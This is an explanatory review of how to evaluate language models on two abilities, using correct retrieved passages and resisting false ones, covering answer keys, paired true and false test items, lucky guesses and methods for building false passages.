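# Measuring whether a language model follows correct passages and resists false ones

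## The two abilities and why one test cannot show both

A language model can answer a factual question from what it memorised in training or from the text in its prompt, and either source can be wrong. A passage is text that a person or a search system puts in the prompt as evidence for the question. It may supply a fact the model lacks, or contradict something the model memorised correctly. People who build on such a model want it to change a wrong answer when given a correct passage and to keep a right answer when given a false one.

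*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" One passage describes Tami Lynn, born in New Orleans in 1942, and supports the right answer. A second passage changes only the name, to Anne Archer. It reads just as smoothly but supports a wrong answer.

A good model answers "Tami Lynn" when given the first passage, whether or not it had her name in memory. Given the second, a good model that remembers Tami Lynn still gives that answer, and preferably mentions that the passage names someone else. Models often leave this out. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts all five could recall, and only about a third of the replies flagged the conflict. A model that has never come across the song has only the false passage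 as evidence, so the best it can do is admit that it does not know.

### Memory, retrieval and conflict

To find out what a model has in memory, researchers ask it the question without a passage and record its reply, called the closed-book answer. The question is a known item for that model if the answer is right, and an unknown item if the answer is wrong or the model declines to answer. Known items differ between models, so each model needs its own closed-book run.

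A closed-book answer is sometimes only weak evidence of what a model has in memory. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had models write out the background to their closed-book answers, then asked the questions again and gave each model its own text as evidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure, ChatGPT changed 4.7% of its answers and the open model Vicuna-33B changed 16.6%.

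Most passages reach a model through retrieval, in which a search component finds documents related to the question and the system pastes them into the prompt. Systems use retrieval because a model's memory has gaps and goes out of date. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without a passage, answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly. But retrieval also introduces errors. In May 2024, a search engine's AI answers included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both pieces of advice matched the retrieved pages, which were a forum joke and a satirical article respectively.

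Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the passage supports one answer and the model's closed-book answer is different. Conflicts are hard for the model to resolve because a true passage that corrects a wrong memory and a false passage that contradicts a right one both disagree with its memory. Pham Van and Tran show formally that a symmetric measure of how far the passage moves the model's output can show that a conflict exists but not which side is right.

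### The four cases

There are four cases, depending on the state of the model's memory and whether the passage is true. For each case, the table lists the best response and what two very simple strategies would produce: always copying the passage's answer, and always ignoring the passage.

| Case | Best response | Always copy | Always ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known item, true passage | Give the answer that memory and passage share | Right | Right |
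| Unknown item, true passage | Take the answer from the passage | Right | Wrong, or no answer |
| Known item, false passage | Keep the remembered answer and mention the conflict | Wrong | Right |
| Unknown item, false passage | Abstain | Wrong | Wrong, or no answer |

An unknown item with a false passage is the awkward case because neither source holds the right answer. Pham Van and Tran argue for abstaining by scoring a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability q of being right then scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is above zero only if q is above one half. A model should therefore give its most probable candidate when that candidate is more likely right than wrong, and abstain otherwise. The threshold is higher if a wrong answer loses more points than a right one gains.

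*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into almost the same four groups and trains models to reply "I don't know" when neither source has the answer. In that group, the researchers rank even the correct answer below "I don't know", reasoning that rewarding a right answer without evidence encourages speculation. The passages in that group lack the answer, usually because the search returned noise, but unlike false passages they need not support a wrong one. For Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, the group holds 1,241 of 3,610 questions.

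A planted answer, the specific wrong answer that a false passage supports, makes abstaining much harder. Setiawan told three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) to abstain when the retrieved text did not contain enough information. When the answer was simply missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When one of the five passages contained a planted answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those replies repeated the planted answer. The models know the answers to some of these questions and not others, and Setiawan debatably counts every reply as a failure, including the few that gave the true answer. Still, the models treated a passage with a wrong answer as sufficient evidence.

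Sometimes the false passage agrees with the model's wrong memory, so there is no conflict to detect. Setiawan's second check, which looked for contradictions between the passages and the closed-book answer, failed in this situation.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, test each question with a correct passage and with an incorrect one. They note that accuracy with incorrect passages, a common measure, cannot exceed closed-book accuracy, because a wrong passage cannot help with a question the model could not answer from memory. A model that answers 44% of questions from memory can therefore score at most 44%, however well it judges passages. This makes it hard to compare models with different memories, which is a good reason to measure resistance only on questions the model can answer from memory.

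### Two strategies that need no judgment

To test only whether a model accepts correction, a researcher would naturally ask it questions it doesn't know the answer to, add a true passage to each, and count how often it answers correctly. A model that copies whatever the passage supports would score 100%.

Suppose another researcher cares only about misinformation. The natural test is to add false passages to questions the model already answers correctly and count how often it keeps its right answer. A model that ignores every passage scores 100%. This behavior requires no training, since deleting the passage from the prompt has the same effect.

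If the two models swap tests, both score zero, because the copying model adopts every planted answer and the ignoring model uses none of the true passages. Neither model judges whether a passage is correct, yet each has a perfect score on one test that its developer could truthfully publish. Adding true passages for questions the models can already answer without a passage would not expose the problem, because both strategies get those questions right.

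Wu, Wu and Zou tested in both directions in *ClashEval*, a 2024 benchmark, because a model that ignores every passage can trivially pass a dataset that measures only the rejection of wrong ones. By the same reasoning, a model that copies every passage can pass any dataset in which all the passages are true.

No serious system follows either strategy completely, but many come close. Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen existing methods on questions whose context (here a set of facts from the database Wikidata) they could switch from right to wrong while keeping the question the same. Their score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the Qwen model, methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that rely on the model's memory first largely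 avoided such low scores on wrong contexts, but scored only 40 and 1 on right ones. No existing method did well on both. Someone who tested only with right contexts would have chosen a context-following method without learning how badly it does on wrong ones.

### How tests came to cover both directions

The early results, from 2021 to 2023, come from models that are now several generations old, but they are still worth knowing because for a while they seemed to contradict each other.

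Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by entity substitution, replacing every mention of the answer in a passage with another name. In their example, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They used questions the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, rather than questions it had answered correctly without a passage. After the substitution, a model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models did so more often.

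Longpre and colleagues considered this a fault and wanted the answer "Taiwan". They added substituted passages to the training data, after which the models almost never answered from memory. Accuracy on unaltered passages from unfamiliar material also rose by 4 to 7 points, so the training helped where passages were true. But a model that always copied the passage's answer would have scored perfectly on the substituted passages, so that measure could not show whether the trained model had lost the ability to resist false passages.

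Two years later Xie and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They suspected that substituted passages were unconvincing because the rest of the text could contradict the new answer, as when a passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. So they picked an answer that differed from the one the model remembered and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it from scratch. They then measured how often the model gave its remembered answer, counting only replies that gave either that answer or the passage's. On PopQA, with two such passages and none supporting the remembered answer, the share was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. With one passage supporting each answer, it rose to 43.0% and 65.4%, so the models were not simply copying whatever they read.

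Xie and colleagues kept questions on which the model's memory was wrong, and on some of those the opposing passage was true, so the model was right to yield. The low figures therefore do not by themselves show that the model is gullible. A rate that pools these questions with ones where the passage was false measures how receptive a model is, but not whether that receptiveness did good or harm.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results to how coherent the passages were. Newer models follow contradicting passages even more often. When shown a single sentence that contradicted the usual answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, counting all questions, not only those whose answers the models already knew. Part of the reason may be that a sentence followed by a question looks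 like a reading exercise. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge, the rate for the five models tested fell to between 6% and 71%.

Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) were the first to test both abilities, in *Intuitive or Dependent?*. They sorted questions by whether each model could answer them correctly without a passage, then gave the model false passages for the questions it could answer and true passages for those it could not. ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B were both better at using a correct passage than at resisting a misleading one. ClashEval followed in 2024, as did the work of Huang and colleagues, which paired each question with both a correct and an incorrect passage.

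Later work matched the true and false passages more closely. In *MisleadQA* (2026), by Wang, Chu and colleagues, the two passages differ only in the value they assert, so a difference in the answers cannot come from style or length. Across six open-weight models, the false passage alone led to the planted answer on 75.4% of known items. Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use only context that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. With passages that were true but about the wrong year, place or entity, this instruction roughly halved how often the models chose the planted answer, mostly because they abstained far more often. It also lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was there, which a count of planted answers alone would not show.

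Measuring both abilities on one model takes six steps:

1. Choose the answer key, which is the rule for what counts as correct when the passage and the facts disagree.
2. Build paired items, with the same question under a true and a false passage, and run the model closed-book to separate known from unknown items. Grade every reply as the right answer, the planted answer, some other answer or an abstention.
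3. Compute the correction rate (the share of unknown items on which the model takes the right answer from a true passage) and the false adoption rate (the share of known items on which it takes the planted answer from a false one). From the two together, work out how well the model tells true passages from false ones, separately from how readily it adopts passages of any kind.
4. Weight the results by the mix of true and false passages, and of known and unknown items, that the model will meet in use.
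5. Change one setting that makes the model trust passages more or less, and plot the pair of rates at each value. The line through these points is the trade-off curve.
6. Compare any proposed method with that curve, to find out whether it improves both abilities or buys one at the expense of the other.

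## Choosing what counts as a correct answer

Suppose a model answers "Europe" when asked which continent Kyiv is in, but answers "South America" when the same question comes with a passage that places Kyiv "in the northwestern part of the continent of South America". The answer key determines whether the second answer counts as correct.

The item comes from ConFiQA, a benchmark introduced in *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) to measure how closely models stick to a supplied text. Bi, Huang and colleagues count "South America" as correct and call "Europe" a stubborn response. Wu and colleagues use the opposite rule in ClashEval. They count an error, which they call context bias, when a model is right without a passage but wrong with a false one. The same reply to the same passage therefore scores 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

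A third possible rule gives credit for telling the user that the passage and the facts disagree. The table applies all three rules to four replies.

| Reply | Passage key | Factual key | Open-conflict key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "South America" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Europe" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The passage has South America, but Kyiv is in Europe" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "South America, going by the passage, though that looks wrong" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

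No reply can score 1 under all three, so a tester has to choose. ConFiQA counts the third reply as stubborn, the same as a bare "Europe". Bi and colleagues give a real example in which Llama-3-8B answered that J.R.R. Tolkien, "not Hikaru Nakamura", wrote *The Silmarillion*. They label this answer stubborn, although the user learns from it that the passage is wrong.

### Where the passage defines the truth

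The passage key is the right one when the supplied text makes the answer true. A tenant who asks when a lease ends wants the date in the lease, even if leases usually end on a different date. Someone who asks who rules a country in a novel wants the novel's ruler. A model that replaces either answer with one from memory has made a mistake.

It also suits tasks where the model has to report what a document claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) gives the example of extracting clinical notes, where the model should keep the symptoms a patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge. In the paper's experiment, 22 model versions summarised pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. The model agreed with the claim in one document and disagreed with it in the other. A summary passed if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate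 disclaimer. Every model was less faithful to claims it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. On safety-related documents, one version of Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases.

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) mark answers to school science questions as correct if they match the passage, even when the passage is false. For about 1,000 multiple-choice questions, they picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes centuries of research into magnetic wood. A model scores 1 if it answers that wood is magnetic and 0 if it answers that wood is buoyant.

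Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly, the highest of 18 models. When given the invented evidence, it chose the passage's answer 47.5% of the time and ranked seventeenth, while Mistral-7B rose from last place to third. GPT-4o presumably lost many of its points by giving answers like "wood is buoyant", which would be correct under the factual key.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) extends the passage key by pairing each question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contains enough information to answer it. When the model is given the other passage, even a correct answer counts as a possible sign that it relied on memory.

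*FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to test models with false passages even when the aim is to make them accept true ones. With ordinary search results, a wrong answer can come from a bad search or from a model that ignored a good result. If the tester chooses the passage and changes one fact in it, a wrong answer must come from the model ignoring the passage. An invented fact can also stand in for a genuine update, since the model cannot have memorised it.

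This works better for some facts than for others. The 41 relations in ConFiQA include some that change, such as heads of government, chief executives and head coaches, and some that don't, such as continents, native languages and who wrote a book. A sensible reader would accept a passage naming an unfamiliar head coach, since it may well be newer than the model's training data, but a passage that places Kyiv in South America can only be a mistake. ConFiQA scores both the same way.

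The passage key also causes problems when another model does the grading, because the grader has memorised the facts too. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) examines texts that nine open-weight models wrote from true and false data. One grading model put the loss of faithfulness on false data at 0.049 points, about 1% of the scale, while another put it at 0.177 for the same texts. Compared with human labels, the graders scored texts based on true data slightly more leniently, by several times the 0.049-point loss.

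### Questions about the world

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg. When they changed the dose in the passage to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, the same wrong figure it had given without a passage. The passage key would count the first reply as a success and the second as a failure. But someone asking about a drug wants the true dose, and is much better off with an answer of 20 mg than 300 mg.

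For questions like this, the passage is only evidence, so the factual key is the right one. Of the first two keys, only it can measure both abilities, because resisting a false passage never counts as a success under the passage key.

The tester's factual key can be wrong or out of date. If a passage is newer than the key, a model that correctly updates its answer loses a point. Wu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by taking each question, its reference answer and its passage from the same source page.

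### What the prompt asks for

A model can only be fairly scored on what it was asked to do. Wu and colleagues tried several instructions with GPT-4. In the strict one, they told it to "absolutely strictly adhere" to the context and not to rely on previous knowledge. In the loose one, they told it to consider the context but use reasonable judgment based on what it knew. GPT-4 followed the context less often under the loose instruction, especially when it was confident of its own answer.

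Under the strict instruction, "South America" is what the user asked for. A tester who scores it against the facts penalises the model for following the instruction, and the models that follow instructions most reliably will look the most easily misled. Scoring by the passage is just as unfair under the loose instruction.

The main ClashEval results use a wording between the two: "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." Wu and colleagues based it on templates from popular software libraries, so it is realistic, but a reasonable person could read it as either an order to answer from the context or an offer of help. GPT-4o adopted the false passage's answer on 60.8% of known items, and in some of those cases it was probably following the prompt. FaithEval's prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the passage key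 is fair there, and GPT-4o's score of 47.5% shows a failure to follow instructions.

ConFiQA is less clear. The examples that Bi and colleagues print contain a context and a plain question, with no instruction about which source to prefer. When they added "based on the given text" to the question, the share of replies giving the passage's answer rose from 61.5% to 72.0% for Llama-2-7B and from 24.0% to 38.3% for Qwen2-7B, but fell from 35.8% to 25.7% for Llama-3-8B. The original scores must therefore partly reflect how each model interpreted an unclear request. Jeripity Venkata's experiment supports this, since telling models to use their own knowledge sharply reduced how often they followed a contradicting sentence.

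A test of whether a model can tell true passages from false ones should ask for the true answer, warn that the passage may be wrong, and use the same wording with both kinds of passage. Developers of deployed systems often can't do this. They may tell a model to answer only from the company's documents, to stop it from making things up, but still not want it to repeat a dangerous dose from one of them. If they score answers against the facts, the model has to disobey its instructions to be marked correct, and if they score against the document, repeating the dangerous dose counts as correct.

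### Stating the conflict openly

A model with such an instruction can report what the document claims and warn the user that it looks wrong. Luo and colleagues built their test around this possibility. They started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that were suitable and that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document supporting either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, without being told which answer was right.

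One of the false documents concerns a man with a stab wound to the chest. His symptoms call for draining the sac around the heart, but the document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The user asks for help using the document to update an emergency department's trauma protocol. This is not a factual question, so the response has no short answer to compare with the passage or the facts. It should be judged on whether it warns the user about the error before the protocol goes into use.

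Luo and colleagues therefore grade whether the model carries out the task, whether it flags and corrects the false claim, and whether it makes clear what came from the document. They also check whether the reader could verify the claim, and whether a model that refuses suggests an alternative. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. It is not obvious how to compare these two strategies using a factual answer key.

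In a simpler multiple-choice version, models that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model adopted the false claim without comment. Some models, mainly Gemini and Qwen, flagged the conflict but still chose the false answer. Both failures score 0 under the factual key, although in the second the user at least gets a warning. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

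Models flagged nearly all of the documents they rated least plausible but only about a quarter of those they rated most plausible. FaithEval's passages misled the five models less than any other set in the comparison. A model that rejects the claim that wood is magnetic may still accept a subtle medical error, which a user is also least likely to catch.

A model can also do well under the open-conflict key by simply attaching a warning to every passage. Luo and colleagues checked for this by including documents based on the right answers. Models flagged far fewer of these, but still some. Ming and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed. On ordinary passages with no disagreement, this instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. To test both abilities, it makes sense to score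 the answer by the facts and record warnings separately, on true passages as well as false ones.

### Less faithful, or harder to fool?

Bi and colleagues found that larger and newer models followed ConFiQA's false passages less often, a result they called counterintuitive. The table lists some of their results on single-fact questions. The rest of the replies fit neither column.

| Model | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the factual answer |
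|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 56.7% |

GPT-4o ranks last of the four models under the passage key but first under the factual key, which would lead readers to conclude that newer models are harder to mislead. Bi and colleagues caution that the trend needs more experiments. Zahraei and colleagues later found a similar pattern in summaries: the gap between claims a model agreed with and claims it disagreed with grew from 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 26.1 for the 70B version.

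The factual reading may be too generous, though. The percentages cover all questions, not only those the model can answer correctly without a passage, so a larger model may do better simply because it can answer more of them unaided. All the passages are also false, so a model that ignored them would do well.

Wu and colleagues' ClashEval results help with the second doubt. When GPT-4o's own answer was wrong and the passage was right, it adopted the passage's answer 90.3% of the time, so it does not ignore passages in general. But it also adopted false answers from passages on 60.8% of known items, far above the 12.1% on ConFiQA. One likely reason is that ConFiQA uses facts about very popular Wikipedia subjects, while ClashEval includes obscure villages and tennis partners.

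Bi and colleagues treated the low scores as a fault and used training to correct it. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one reply in a pair over the other. In each pair, the preferred reply followed the false passage and the rejected one gave the factual answer. After training, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 74.3% of the time, up from 24.0%, and the factual answer 11.6% of the time, down from 43.3%.

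To check for side effects, they ran TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found little change. On this basis they recommend such training as standard practice. But they ran TruthfulQA without passages, so the result shows only that the models still had their knowledge, not that they would use it against a false passage. The drop to 11.6% suggests that the models mostly would not.

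### Better answers, weaker response to evidence

A score on true passages alone can mislead in the other direction. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes its own answers while a larger teacher model guides it at each step towards the choices the teacher would make. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, trained Qwen3-4B this way to answer questions about scientific papers. For the test, they also made a copy of each paper in which they changed the one fact that determined the answer, updated other mentions of it and left everything else alone. A model that relies on the paper should change its answer when given the edited copy.

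| Result on QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Kept the original answer on the edited paper | 20.1% | 35.8% |

The last row covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original paper, so the two columns cover somewhat different questions. Xu and colleagues call this behavior evidence bypass. Testing only with the original papers would have shown a gain of 3.4 points and no sign of a problem. On PeerQA, a second set of questions about papers, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the originals and fell by 2.6 on the edited copies.

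The other measurements make it unlikely that the student simply became better at resisting false documents. The last row would look like progress under the factual key, because the edited papers misreport real research. But when Xu and colleagues deleted the evidence, the student correctly abstained 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%. The share of its claims that the paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%. Bypass also grew by about 20 points on the questions where the student had most strongly favored the original answer without seeing the paper, compared with about 5 points where it had favored it least. These results fit a student that relies more on its prior preferences whatever the paper contains. In any case, the passage key is the right one for a question about what a given document reports.

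Ordinary training data can't correct this, because each question comes with only one document. A student that reads the document gets the same reward as one that already favors the right answer. Xu and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of documents supporting different answers. Accuracy was 51.9% on the original papers and 42.7% on the edited ones, which keeps most of the gain and recovers about two thirds of the loss. In another version, they showed the teacher the exact words that settled the answer. This raised accuracy to 60.6% and 52.6%, so accuracy can improve without making the model less responsive to evidence.

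### How recent faithfulness methods were tested

In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have the model write out what it knows about a question, find the parts of the context that bear on those facts, and reason about any differences before answering. They tested this on FaithEval, on RealtimeQA (questions about recent news), and on versions of two reading datasets, MuSiQue and SQuAD, to which Ying and colleagues had added conflicts. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's FaithEval score from 63.3% to 79.8%.

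Without any passage, the same model scored 7.6% on FaithEval's grade-school science questions. The score is so low because the answer key marks the right answers as wrong.

The error analysis has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues distinguish over-confidence errors, where the model answers from memory instead of the context, from incorrect-match errors, where it uses the context but takes the wrong information from it. They found that earlier methods reduced over-confidence errors by 6.65 points on average and increased incorrect-match errors by 6.42. Under the factual key, an over-confidence error on a false passage is often a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also criticise methods that make models adopt claims without checking whether they are correct, but a model that rejected a false claim would score lower on their conflict tests.

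FIDES, a method from Yu and colleagues, compares the model's predictions with and without the passage at each step as the model writes. It then shifts the output toward the passage, most strongly where the two predictions conflict. They tested it on Natural Questions with swapped answers, and on PopQA and TriviaQA with false passages, keeping only questions for which the models had strong memories. As a control, they used unaltered Natural Questions.

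The table shows how both sets of tests cover the four cases.

| Case | FaithfulRAG | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Known item, true passage | Part of the conflict-free MuSiQue and SQuAD | Part of the unaltered Natural Questions |
| Unknown item, true passage | Probably part of the same sets and of RealtimeQA, with no separate score | Part of the same control, with no separate score |
| Known item, false passage | Covered, but adopting the false answer counts as right | Covered, with the same scoring |
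| Unknown item, false passage | Mixed with known items, with the same scoring | Mixed into the swapped Natural Questions, but largely filtered out of the other two |

Yu and colleagues state that FIDES "can faithfully follow wrong evidence" and do not present it as a guarantee of factual correctness. On PopQA, FIDES raised the share of Llama-2-7B's replies that gave the false passage's answer from 61.3% to 88.6%. They report this as an improvement in fidelity, but because the model had strong memories about these questions, it is also close to a 27-point rise in the false adoption rate. None of the main results for either method separately measures how often a model with a wrong memory gives the right answer after reading a correct passage, which is the main reason to want a model that follows its passages.

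## Building paired test items and grading the answers

One item that Wang and colleagues wrote for MisleadQA asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on January 1, 1997. The right answer is $4.25 an hour. The true passage states that figure for that date in one sentence, and the false passage is the same sentence with $5.15 instead. The state's minimum was $5.15 a year later, so the error is believable. The model chooses from $4.25, $5.15, two rates from other years, and "Insufficient information".

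A tester works through items like this in the following order:

1. Ask the model each question without a passage.
2. Sort the questions into known and unknown items, separately for each model. In MisleadQA, the six models answered between 388 and 512 of the 959 questions correctly.
3. Write a true and a false passage for each question, matched in length, style and the number of times they state their answer.
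4. Ask each question again with each passage, in separate requests, and change nothing else in the prompt.
5. Label every reply as correct, planted, abstention or other.

The correction rate comes from unknown items with true passages, and the false adoption rate from known items with false ones. The remaining runs are useful as checks. If a model gets a known item wrong with a true passage, the passage may be badly written or the model may be unable to use it. Wang and colleagues exclude such items, which make up less than 1% of the known items, from part of their analysis. Unknown items with false passages show how often a model adopts a planted answer when it does not know the correct one.

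The label "other" matters because a wrong answer isn't always the planted one. In Setiawan's test, 63% of answers repeated the planted answer, only 3% were right, and the remaining third were wrong in some other way. A tester who checks only whether answers are right would count that third as false adoptions, and one who checks only for the planted answer would count it as resistance.

Step 4 rules out even small changes to the prompt because they can affect the answers. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital in several ways. Changing only the wording of the question changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Huang and colleagues found that the order of the parts matters too. When given false passages, GPT-4o-mini answered 48% of TriviaQA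 questions correctly if the question came before the passage, but 33% if it came after.

### Lucky guesses

With four options to choose from, a model with nothing in memory still gets a quarter of the questions right, so some known items are only lucky guesses. Let k be the share of questions whose answers the model really knows, and suppose that it picks evenly among the four options on all the others. Its accuracy without a passage is then

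a = k + (1 − k)/4

so the share it really knows is

k = (4a − 1)/3

Lucky guesses make up (1 − k)/4 of all questions, and therefore (1 − k)/(4a) of the correct answers. Counting the wrong answers and dividing by three gives the number of lucky guesses more quickly, because a model that guesses evenly among four options gets three questions wrong for each one it gets right.

| Accuracy without a passage | Really known | Lucky guesses among the correct answers |
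|---|---|---|
| 84% | 79% | 6% |
| 75% | 67% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 37% | 16% | 57% |

Lucky guesses are a minor problem for a strong model on easy questions. On RedditQA, a four-option test from Huang and colleagues, three models scored between 76.7% and 84.1% without a passage, so only about 6% to 10% of their correct answers would be lucky guesses. At an accuracy of 37%, most of the items counted as known would be lucky guesses.

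Lucky guesses raise the false adoption rate because the model has no learned answer to compete with the false passage. Suppose two models both adopt the planted answer on 40% of the questions whose answers they have learned and on 90% of those they guessed correctly. If the first model's accuracy without a passage is 75%, its measured false adoption rate is 46%. If the second model's accuracy is 37%, its rate is 68%, even though the two models differ only in how many answers they have learned.

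The four-option formula overestimates lucky guesses when models can abstain, because it treats abstentions as wrong guesses. Without a passage, the models in MisleadQA averaged 47.9% right, 43.3% wrong and 8.8% abstentions. Random guessing among four options gives about one right answer for every three wrong ones, so lucky guesses would account for a third of the 43.3%, or 14.4 points. That is about 30% of the items counted as known, whereas putting 47.9% straight into the formula gives 36%.

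Models also don't guess evenly. Before they saw any passage, the six models chose the planted answer on 22.6% of the questions and the other two wrong answers on a combined 20.7%. The planted answer was thus chosen about twice as often as either of the others, probably because it is the correct answer for a nearby year or a similar place. The correction is therefore only a rough estimate, and it doesn't identify which items were guesses.

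Sorting can also go wrong in the other direction, when a fact the model has in memory is filed as unknown. Huang and colleagues found that many PopQA questions were ambiguous. "Who directs Amy?" has several right answers because several films have that title, but the answer key accepted only one. They added details to such questions and accepted more synonyms. Without these repairs, a model that names the director of a different *Amy* is marked wrong, and the tester files the fact as unknown. The same happens when a cautious model declines to answer a question it could have answered. If the model then answers correctly when given a true passage, the tester counts a correction, even though the model may already have had the fact in memory.

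### Checking what the model really knows

The simplest remedy for lucky guesses is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count the answer as known only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses evenly among four options would pass three rounds on about one question in 64.

Repeating a test exposes guessing only if the guesses vary. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* includes an experiment in which nine models classified sets of facts as true, altered or invented, five times each. The small model Gemma 4 E2B gave the same label all five times on 93.4% of the sets, but it was right on only 36.2%, barely above the 33% expected by chance. It labelled almost everything true. A model that nearly always gives the same label will pass a repeated test whenever that label is correct.

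In a multiple-choice test, the habit may be a preference for a certain letter, which the tester can expose by reordering the options. Wang and colleagues tried three orders on 200 questions. Of the items that a model had answered correctly in the original order, only 62% stayed correct in all three. On those more reliable items, false passages led to the planted answer 55.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% on the full set of known items.

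These averages over six models allow only rough arithmetic, but they imply that the models adopted the planted answer on nearly all the items that dropped out, as one would expect if the models had answered those items correctly by luck. Wang and colleagues point out that the stricter rule also changes which questions remain, so the fall is not due to option positions alone.

Paraphrasing a question tests whether the model's answer depends on the wording. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, asked each model seven paraphrases of every question. In an example with four paraphrases, Llama-2-7B named Mark Lowry as the singer of "Mary, Did You Know?" three times and Brandy Clark once. A tester who asked only once could have recorded either name as the model's answer from memory. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase,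 so the tester still has to check the answer against the key.

Free-form questions prevent most lucky guesses because they don't list options. Guessing can still work when there are few possible answers, as with continents or official languages. Short answers and multiple-choice answers usually agree. Li and colleagues cite earlier figures from Xie and colleagues showing agreement of 94% for ChatGPT, 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for Llama-2-7B. The main drawback of free-form answers is that they are harder to grade.

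Free-form questions, each asked in several paraphrases, work best for most purposes. A question counts as known if the model answers every paraphrase correctly, and as unknown if it answers every one incorrectly. The rest are best reported as a separate group, since forcing them into either of the others would bring back the sorting errors. Because this strict rule counts only the facts the model remembers most reliably as known, it makes the model look more resistant than it is on questions it half knows. Testers should therefore report how many items fall into each group.

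### Ways of making a false passage

Changing a single value, as in the Nebraska item, gives the most closely matched true and false passages. The tester can also choose how wrong the figure is, as ClashEval does with drug doses. But the method works only for facts that can be stated as a single value, and the resulting passages are often only a sentence long.

Entity swaps extend the idea to ordinary text. Setiawan used a program to collect names from all the passages and group them by type. He then replaced every mention of the right answer with another name of the same type and, where possible, a similar length. For example, Tami Lynn became Anne Archer. If the answer was a year or number, he shifted it instead. Finally, he confirmed that the right answer no longer appeared in the text.

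Setiawan found a clean swap for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Most of the questions that remain have a name, date or number as the answer, so the results may not apply to other kinds of questions. In an audit of 200 swaps, 87% were fluent or borderline. A model might reject the other 13% for bad writing alone. Even a fluent swap leaves the passage's other details unchanged, and these can reveal that the answer is false.

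A language model can rewrite the passage so that the rest of the text fits the false answer. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for three of their datasets, then filtered out giveaway words such as "fake" and "imaginary". Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write the whole account from scratch. But if the true passages come from websites and the false ones from a chatbot, a model could tell them apart by style without checking the facts, so the same writer should produce both.

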